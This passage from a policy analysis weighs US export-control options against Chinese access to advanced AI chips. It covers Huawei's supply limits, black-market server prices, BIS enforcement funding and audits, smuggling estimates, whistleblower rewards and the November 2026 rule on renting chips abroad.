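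The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead, 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. So about a third of this "domestic" supply depends on foreign parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Processors are less of a problem, since SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had more than enough capacity to make them.

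Huawei remains far behind Nvidia even under more optimistic assumptions about its production. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. CFR still estimated Huawei's total computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Huawei is trying to catch up. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has brought its next training chip forward by three quarters but admits that supply can't keep up. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the two Korean firms' current products. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in the same week that no Chinese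 manufacturer was making HBM in volume.

How much closing a route would hurt China depends more on the amount of computing to be replaced than on the comparison with Nvidia. ChinaTalk estimates rented computing at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. Replacing that with Ascends would take about 14 months of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, and Huawei already can't meet demand. Closing a large route would therefore probably leave Chinese developers with less computing for the next year or two, however much they were willing to pay.

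That may not last. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei will produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, but Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. At that rate, Huawei could replace today's rented computing in about a month, although Chinese demand will have grown by then.

Counting H100-equivalents also overstates how useful the Ascends are, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

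### What buyers pay for smuggled chips

The best public evidence of imposed cost is the price of Nvidia's B300 server, which contains eight advanced chips that the company can't legally sell to China. The price in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million ($1 million) in April 2026, while the US list price was about $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* cites a later Financial Times figure of more than 8 million yuan. Quotes in Shenzhen were more than 15 million yuan in September and 17 million in October, according to *倒卖B300*, an article on resellers in the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经杂志). In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

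In late 2025, buyers of smuggled servers were paying little more than the US list price, and a year later they faced a very large premium. Enforcement was one cause. Industry sources quoted by The Standard said that a crackdown had dried up black-market supply, but they also pointed to strong demand. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites another cause, a Chinese customs freeze on chips that buyers could have imported legally. It also reports that servers built on the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price and that companies were modifying gaming chips to run AI, as one would expect if buyers could not get enough of the better chips.

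These are mostly asking prices, and many deals fall through. The Caijing article follows a broker who went to Shenzhen to find B300s and hadn't completed a sale after nearly two months. One seller would sell a server only if the buyer also agreed to buy eight more for later delivery. Fraud and wasted time are also imposed costs, but the price doesn't include them.

When chips are scarce, smugglers charge what buyers will pay, and much of the premium may be profit rather than cost. If a crackdown adds 4 to a smuggler's costs, the smuggler may absorb it and leave the buyer's price unchanged. The 160 in the example depends on smugglers passing the whole cost on to buyers. If they don't, enforcement burdens AI developers mainly by reducing the number of chips that get through.

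Smuggled chips now look expensive even beside domestic ones. At 17 million yuan, a B300 server costs about $23,000 per petaflop (a quadrillion operations a second, here on 4-bit numbers), using Epoch AI's speed figures. In September, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for an Ascend 950DT, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is about $19,000 per petaflop. The comparison favours Huawei because it sets a single card against a complete server. Still, few buyers would pay the B300 price if they could get plenty of Ascends that worked as well.

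The fallback is also getting more expensive. Huawei's price had risen 20% to 50% in two months because of the memory shortage, to nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed.

### A precedent from cocaine

Comparing programmes fairly requires measuring them against the same result. In the RAND study *Controlling Cocaine*, Rydell and Everingham (1994) estimated how much extra money each of four programmes would need to reduce US cocaine consumption by 1% of a year's total, adding up the effects over 15 years and discounting later ones.

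| Programme | Extra spending needed |
|---|---|
| Control in the countries that produce cocaine | $783 million |
| Interdiction on the way to the United States | $366 million |
| Domestic enforcement | $246 million |
| Treatment of heavy users | $34 million |

The estimates for enforcement depend on cost imposition. Spending $246 million more on domestic enforcement would cost the cocaine trade about $750 million, or about $3 for every dollar spent, because dealers would replace seized drugs and demand compensation for the risk of prison. Dealers would pass the cost on, raising prices by 2%, and Rydell and Everingham assumed that each 1% rise in price reduces consumption by 0.5%.

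Treatment reduces consumption directly rather than through the price. The $34 million would pay for 19,500 treatments, which would reduce consumption by 0.6 tonnes during treatment and 2.4 tonnes afterwards. Domestic enforcement imposed three times its own cost on dealers but was still seven times as expensive as treatment for the same reduction in consumption. An official comparing chip controls should likewise ask how many H100-equivalents each million dollars denies the adversary, or how many months of delay it causes, as well as how much cost it imposes.

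The treatment estimate is open to question. It assumes that 13% of heavy users don't return to heavy use after treatment, but some of them might have quit anyway. When Rydell and Everingham ignored any benefits after treatment, its cost rose to about $170 million, still below the $246 million for enforcement. They also found that consumption would have to be seven times as sensitive to price for enforcement to be as cost-effective as treatment.

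Those checks are less reassuring in combination. If treatment had no later benefit and a 1% price rise cut consumption by about 0.7% instead of 0.5%, enforcement would be as cost-effective as treatment. In *Enforcement or Treatment?*, Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham again found treatment by far the most cost-effective, but this was a journal version of the same analysis, not independent confirmation. The National Research Council commissioned a review of the RAND study and a rival one, published as *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (Thomas, Pepper and Manski).

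A programme can also rank first without being worth its cost. Rydell and Everingham acknowledged that treatment might be "merely the least ineffective of four ineffective programs".

### Substitution, deep pockets and costs at home

Imposing costs on Chinese chip buyers can improve the domestic chips they fall back on. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. More customers bring money for new factories, and the customers' engineers help Huawei find and fix software problems.

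In the three-route example, closing the rental route raises the adversary's total cost by 800 if domestic chips still cost 30. If the extra sales eventually lowered the chips' price below about 17, the adversary would pay less than it did before the route closed.

This is a serious objection to long-lasting controls, but there are two reasons not to attribute all the substitution to them. First, memory currently limits Huawei's output, so extra demand mostly raises its prices. Second, Beijing wants substitution with or without the controls. Mills cites a New York Times report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China hadn't approved their import. Measured by TPP, those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make this year.

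Chinese developers can also learn to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek has already done this. If better algorithms cut the adversary's need from 100 units to 80, it could stop buying domestic chips, and its bill would fall from 1,560 to 960. But a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having more chips. Chatham House recommends combining several controls because, it argues, getting around all of them at once takes more resources.

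A rich state may simply pay the higher price. At October's prices, 1,000 smuggled B300 servers would cost about $2 billion more than the same servers bought in the United States. That would ruin a start-up, but the Chinese government could afford it for a project it considered important. Money helps less when supply is limited, and no subsidy is likely to produce enough HBM in the next year or two. Against a wealthy adversary, the defender should therefore give more weight to how much a control reduces or delays supply than to how much it raises prices.

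Cost imposition also hurts the defender's own companies and allies. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the November rule on rented chips, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Asian data centres tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans, and rental prices dipped. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that economic measures of this kind often continue while their targets adapt and "allies absorb unintended costs".

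Nvidia's loss may be small at present. Its then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. Nvidia can therefore probably sell the chips it can't sell to Chinese customers to someone else. The loss would grow if the shortage ended.

These costs belong in S along with the government's own spending, and they can change the ranking. Suppose closing the rental route costs the government 100 and allied data centres 300, while closing the smuggling route costs the government 200 and harms no lawful business. If S includes only government spending, closing the rental route costs the adversary 8 for each 1 spent, and closing the smuggling route costs it 3.2. If S also includes the data centres' losses, the rental figure falls to 2, and closing the smuggling route becomes the better choice.

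## Funding export enforcement

Policing smugglers does little harm to lawful businesses, so it compares well with other controls when the comparison includes those businesses' losses. The argument for spending more on it has four premises: smuggling is large-scale, few people police it, more people would catch or deter more of it, and they could start work under existing law. The evidence for the first two is good, and the law is mostly adequate. It is much harder to show that more officers would reduce chip smuggling, because BIS counts what its officers do, not how many chips they stop.

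### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the totals come from models with very wide ranges. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 processors and those for cards about 400, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable, but used them alongside press reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024.

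Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The supply-side estimate starts with the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations for 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling was detected. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents. The China-side estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one probably moves in a year, which gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into an estimate of 660,000.

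| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and gave it a range of 10% to 80%.

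Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is hard to dismiss, even though two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found far less. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These figures are a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

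Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. In one, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a US manufacturer, to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant had co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of servers to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifically alleges that a smaller amount, $510 million of servers, reached China in April and May 2025, and the charges have not been proved in court.

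The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. According to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI relies on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors for at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse or with a lawful customer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a good reason to investigate it but doesn't show where the chips are.

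Without these two cases, the list shrinks to about 30,000 H100-equivalents. One of the remaining cases, Hao Global, ended in a plea deal and involved 1,776 H100s. Courts have therefore established only a small fraction of the smuggling estimated by the models. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, equals about four months of Huawei's expected 2026 output, so it seems safe to assume that smuggling is large.

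The list also suggests that smuggling is concentrated in large schemes, though these are probably more likely to attract attention. If it is, an investigation that ends one very large scheme does more good than hundreds of small seizures.

### The people who police it

*Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, finds that the enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grew from 171 positions in 2013 to 247 in 2024. The unit's workload grew faster than its staff. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* puts the average agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than at comparable agencies.

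Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, $44 million more than the year before, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee. The administration wants $450 million for 2027. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), testimony by the head of BIS, shows where most of the increase would go.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
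| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives a lower figure for enforcement, about $255 million, perhaps because it defines the category more narrowly. By Kessler's figures, each new enforcement position would cost about $484,000, slightly less than the US list price of one B300 server.

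The 1,077 positions in the request are the total for the whole agency, not the number of new hires. Kessler's figures show 370 new positions in enforcement and 38 for engineers and other technical experts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a law firm, lists 40 more for tariff investigations. That makes about 450 new positions on top of roughly 630 existing ones. The previous year's request used the same format, with 830 positions in total, 245 of them new.

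Funding more positions does not guarantee more staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, found that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the licensing and rule-writing staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with the agency's operations told Bloomberg that many who left were disgruntled employees who didn't want to change how they worked.

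Most of the slowdown in licensing came before the departures. The average time for a licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to a July letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in which Senator Elizabeth Warren blames the agency's current leadership. BIS reports that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Staff losses may have made the slowdown harder to reverse, and the licence requirement for five more countries will add to the work.

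Congress seems willing to pay for more enforcement. On 13 May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a spending bill that, by its own summary, gives BIS the full $450 million (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill dated 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), offers $414 million. Neither bill is law. In September, Congress passed a stopgap to fund the government through 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Stopgaps usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so BIS is probably still spending at about $235 million a year.

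### The powers they already have

New agents could open cases under existing law on their first day. BIS already requires licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are delivered. Miller & Chevalier note that BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, after some confusion over which rules had survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison.

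Those powers are much weaker abroad. BIS officers can visit a data centre in Malaysia, but they usually have to arrange the visit with the host government or the company. Selling smuggled chips inside China isn't a crime there, as Epoch AI points out, so the Chinese resellers have little to fear unless they travel or hold assets elsewhere.

Some of the gaps at home result from policy choices that a larger budget wouldn't change. In November 2025, BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they partly own. According to Warren's letter, as of late July 2026 BIS hadn't added any companies to its blacklist since October 2025, compared with 465 added in 2023. The letter also cites reports that the agency declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. An agent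 who discovers a front company can do little about it if senior officials won't blacklist the company.

Another problem is that the government has only five years to act on a violation. An inspector general's audit found that cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. If BIS learns of a shipment three years after it happens, it could run out of time. David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years.

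### What an extra officer produces

An officer's work can stop chip smuggling in several ways. A tip or a suspicious shipping record becomes a lead. Someone visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there, which BIS calls an end-use check. If they are missing, agents open a case that may end in a fine, a prison sentence or a ban on further exports. Ideally, other smugglers then give up or charge more.

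The checks have the best records. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and officers posted abroad did about 88% of them. If 25 officers did that work, each averaged about 65 checks, and at that rate 40 more officers could do about 2,600 a year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, gives results for 676 checks. Officers rated 38 unfavourable, meaning they found signs of a violation, and couldn't complete another 94. At those rates, 2,600 extra checks would produce about 146 unfavourable results and 360 incomplete checks.

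That is only a rough guide to chips. Specialists presumably check the most suspicious shipments first, so extra checks should find less. On the other hand, checking a large AI data centre may matter far more than checking a crate of machine parts.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors. The export-control analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee about smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put them on other machines. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. Unannounced visits would help, but they require the host country's consent.

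BIS doesn't always carry out or follow up on the checks it has approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had closed the files. As a result, specialists failed to open investigations after five checks and failed to put the Chinese parties on a watch list after 13. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

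The audit cites poor supervision and a computer system that can't send reminders as causes, but not a shortage of officers. The Russia audit found similar disorganization at the start of the process, where specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and in spreadsheets. One specialist looked at transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and most didn't know or use the agency's targeting guidelines. Better software and a supervisor with a list of overdue files would cost very little compared with 290 new agents, and would make each of them more useful.

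The China audit also found that BIS checked about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024. That figure overstates the problem because it covers every kind of product, and most are harmless. The useful figure would be the share of advanced chip shipments inspected, which BIS doesn't publish.

BIS's figures on cases reveal even less about chips than its figures on checks. It counts 65 convictions, 705 detentions of cargo and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. None of the first ten convictions on its list involved AI chips, but they did include cases over firearms sent to Mexico, a machine tool for Russia and aircraft for cocaine smugglers. Detentions and seizures at least stop goods immediately, but BIS doesn't say how many chips were among those goods.

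A big case can also help before anyone goes to court. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the main front company long before prosecutors announced charges. That hold probably did more to stop chips than a trial several years later will.

### Fines and deterrence

Officials often defend the budget by pointing to fines. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary argued new agents would pay for themselves. In fiscal year 2025, the enforcement unit received $87 million, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution (Peters, 2026).

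The fines are an impressive return on investment, but they don't measure how many chips were stopped. If deterrence worked perfectly, there would be no violations and no fines. A single settlement with Cadence, the design-software company, supplied $95 million of the year's $108 million in civil penalties. The largest settlement since then, $252 million from Applied Materials, concerned chipmaking equipment. Large American companies have money and lawyers and usually settle, while a front company in Malaysia can disappear.

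The fines don't show what extra staff would achieve either. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while the enforcement unit's budget barely changed and BIS as a whole lost staff, so the number of officers can't explain the rise. The most likely causes are a few big investigations that began years earlier and a decision to seek larger settlements.

Fines may also be too small to deter chip smugglers. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a B300 server with a US list price of $550,000, the maximum is $1.1 million. In April 2026 the same server sold in China for about $1 million, a mark-up of $450,000. A smuggler who kept the whole mark-up and risked only the fine would break even, on average, at a 41% chance of receiving the maximum fine. By October the mark-up was about $2 million, so the smuggler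 would profit even if BIS imposed the maximum fine every time.

This calculation is crude, because brokers share the mark-up and BIS might value the transaction at the black-market price. But it suggests that prison and the loss of the servers matter more than fines, and that successful enforcement makes the trade more profitable for those who remain in it. Peters wants higher penalties, which would cost almost nothing to enact and would matter most for companies with assets that a US court can reach.

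Nobody has measured how much smuggling the existing officers deter. The black-market price rises are the best sign that enforcement has some effect, though demand and Chinese customs policy also contributed. A break-even calculation is more useful here than a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a range from 189,000 to 1.29 million. If that flow continued, the extra $179 million for enforcement would cost the following amounts for each H100-equivalent kept out of China:

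| Reduction in smuggling | Low estimate of flow | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95,000 | $37,000 | $14,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 | $7,500 | $2,800 |
| 20% | $4,700 | $1,900 | $700 |

For comparison, the servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At the median flow, the government would spend twice that for each H100-equivalent it kept from being smuggled if the funding reduced smuggling by 1%, and less than half that if the reduction were 5%. Preventing one scheme the size of the Super Micro case every six years would achieve the 5% reduction if other smugglers didn't fill the gap, though they would probably fill some of it.

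The table counts the whole increase as spending on chips, but the officers would also pursue other exports, so the true cost per chip is lower. I don't think anyone can say which row is right, but 5% seems plausible for an agency whose agents each have 26 cases and another 19 leads.

### Paying for tips

Rewarding informants is a cheaper way to find large schemes. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would have BIS pay people whose tips about chip smuggling lead to fines. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Senate appropriators also urged BIS to create such a programme.

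The Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which is the usual model, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects. An award on a fine the size of Applied Materials' would be $25 million to $76 million. Few warehouse managers or sales staff would ignore that much money, and the government would pay nothing for a tip that led nowhere, though staff would still have to spend time reading it.

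Tips are also suited to catching fraud that gets past inspections. Someone has to print and attach the false serial numbers, and that person knows something an inspector can't see. Location signals from chips could also supply leads, but they wouldn't show who arranged the sale.

An informer promised a share of a fine gets paid only if BIS collects the fine. An accountant at Super Micro would have had good reason to come forward, but a driver for a front company with no assets would have much less. A fixed payment from BIS's own budget would give the driver a reason too, and the Senate's draft spending bill would allow BIS to use its money for awards to informers.

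An informant program that sent BIS 1,000 leads a year would need people to sort them, so it works best alongside at least some of the new hiring. It could be worthwhile even without that hiring, because a good tip from inside a billion-dollar scheme would deserve an agent's time more than most current cases.

### Can BIS spend the money?

The enforcement unit added 76 positions between 2013 and 2024. It now wants to add 370 in a year. Recruits need background checks and training, and supervising them takes experienced agents away from cases. At the end of fiscal year 2024, before the recent departures, 9% of BIS positions were vacant. In April, BIS aimed to have 100 additional staff by July.

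It is also unclear whether 370 is the right number. GAO found that BIS last planned its workforce comprehensively in 2016. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025), BIS gave GAO no analysis of how it decides how many positions to request each year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that urged Congress to grant the request in full, argues that countering smuggling networks requires more officers and newer technology, but it doesn't derive a number either.

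These are reasons to spread out the hiring rather than refuse the money. The Senate draft would let BIS keep $94 million of its appropriation until it is spent, so a slow start wouldn't waste that part. Software and case tracking can come first because they don't depend on recruits. The 38 engineers and technical experts should also be an early priority, because they decide whether a product needed a licence, and prosecutors can do little without that decision. If BIS hires hundreds of agents but doesn't replace its lost licensing staff, cases may pile up with the remaining licensing staff instead.

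New agents would have little effect on smuggling in 2027. If Congress passed a full-year budget in December and BIS hired quickly, many recruits would start useful work in late 2027 and finish their first big cases around 2030. Overseas checks and holds on shipments could produce results sooner.

### When the chips are legal

A critic could reasonably ask why the government should pursue smugglers while licensing similar chips for sale. The January 2026 rule attaches conditions to H200 licences, and Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify. An exporter must show that US customers won't face shortages, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and sales to China can't exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and disclose likely remote users.

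Although the US has permitted H200 sales to China, Lutnick told senators in April that Nvidia had sold none there. A later report said about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the report suggests that Beijing became the main obstacle. Those chips have more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2025.

There is some evidence that legal chips replace smuggled ones. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months after Washington restricted the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after Washington lifted the restriction in July. A large legal supply of H200s would probably have a similar effect. Each smuggled H100 that BIS stopped would then matter less, because its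 buyer could get a better chip under licence.

The objection is weaker for Blackwells, which Epoch AI estimates made up about half the chips smuggled in 2025. Buyers who want the fastest chips still have to smuggle or rent them. The licences also create enforcement work, since somebody has to check that an H200 buyer's customers are the ones it disclosed. If Beijing releases the Hong Kong stock, BIS should move agents from older chips to Blackwells and the licence conditions. Smuggled H100s and H200s will also remain worth pursuing if Beijing keeps blocking the stock.

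## Closing remote access to chips

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Japan, openly and in its own name, instead of smuggling them. Under BIS's old advice on cloud computing, the data centre broke no law either, provided it had acquired the chips lawfully. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who said that a chip could be in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

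Renting was also cheap. A foreign data centre that buys lawfully pays close to the US price for its servers. Spread over four years of continuous use, a B300 server at the US list price of $550,000 costs about $2 per chip per hour, before electricity and the owner's profit. At October's Shenzhen price of roughly $2.5 million, the hourly cost per chip is about $9. That gap is recent, since smuggled servers cost little more than the list price in late 2025. But even then, a renter didn't have to worry about seizure or fake goods.

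Some of the deals were large. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta, in servers belonging to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had secured most of about 15,000 Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company. In March 2026 the Journal described plans by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to use about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia. The table converts these figures by treating every chip as a B200, a common Blackwell model with a TPP of about 36,000.

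| Customer | Location | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the new 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,200 | 7 |
| Tencent | Japan | up to 15,000 | up to 34,000 | up to 45 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 82,000 | 108 |

These deals total about 121,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the 1.03 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users rent abroad. The rest is harder to trace. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with Chinese part-owners or customers. American banks, hedge funds and pension administrators had invested nearly $7.5 billion in such companies.

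The government seems to have had little better information. In August, officials were still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS announced its rule without saying how much computing was involved.

ChinaTalk estimated that renting was the largest source of Chinese computing, and it was probably also the easiest to use. Tang and Tran call it "a path of least resistance". The weakest-link rule would have made closing this route the first priority, and a regulation costs the government little to issue.

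### What the November rule requires

BIS attached the new requirement to the chip instead of the rental contract, so the supplier has to comply first. Drawing on Morrison Foerster's account, a supplier has to work through these questions before shipping:

1. **Does the rule cover the item?** It covers the advanced chips and servers already on the control list, along with related software and technology, anywhere in the world. A foreign-made server containing a covered US chip counts, however small the chip's share of the server's value.
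2. **Who will use the computing?** The rule concerns companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Beijing company's Singapore office is Chinese for this purpose.
3. **How much will they use?** The threshold is 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole.
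4. **What does the supplier know?** The requirement applies if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide that much computing to such companies. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to ask.

If the answers show that the rule covers the sale, the supplier needs a licence from BIS. The requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later switches them to Chinese customers above the threshold, that change of use needs a licence, even if the chips have changed owners since the original sale.

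Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. This spares an ordinary commercial use, but somebody has to check that the customer is running a recommendation system and not training a chatbot on the same chips.

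The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor therefore needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian, while a German data centre needs one only if it serves enough Chinese customers. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

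### What stays below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips below the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

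A cluster of this size is useful, though too small to train the largest models quickly. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower connections. The run took about two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and would take about five months on 757. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take more than a year if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed.

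The threshold restricts the use of finished models less tightly. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needs two eight-chip H100 servers per copy, so 94 servers could run 47 copies. That is far too few for a popular chatbot but plenty for a research group, and possibly for a hacking team. The 12 million threshold is therefore better suited to slowing the training and mass use of large models than to preventing a few dangerous uses.

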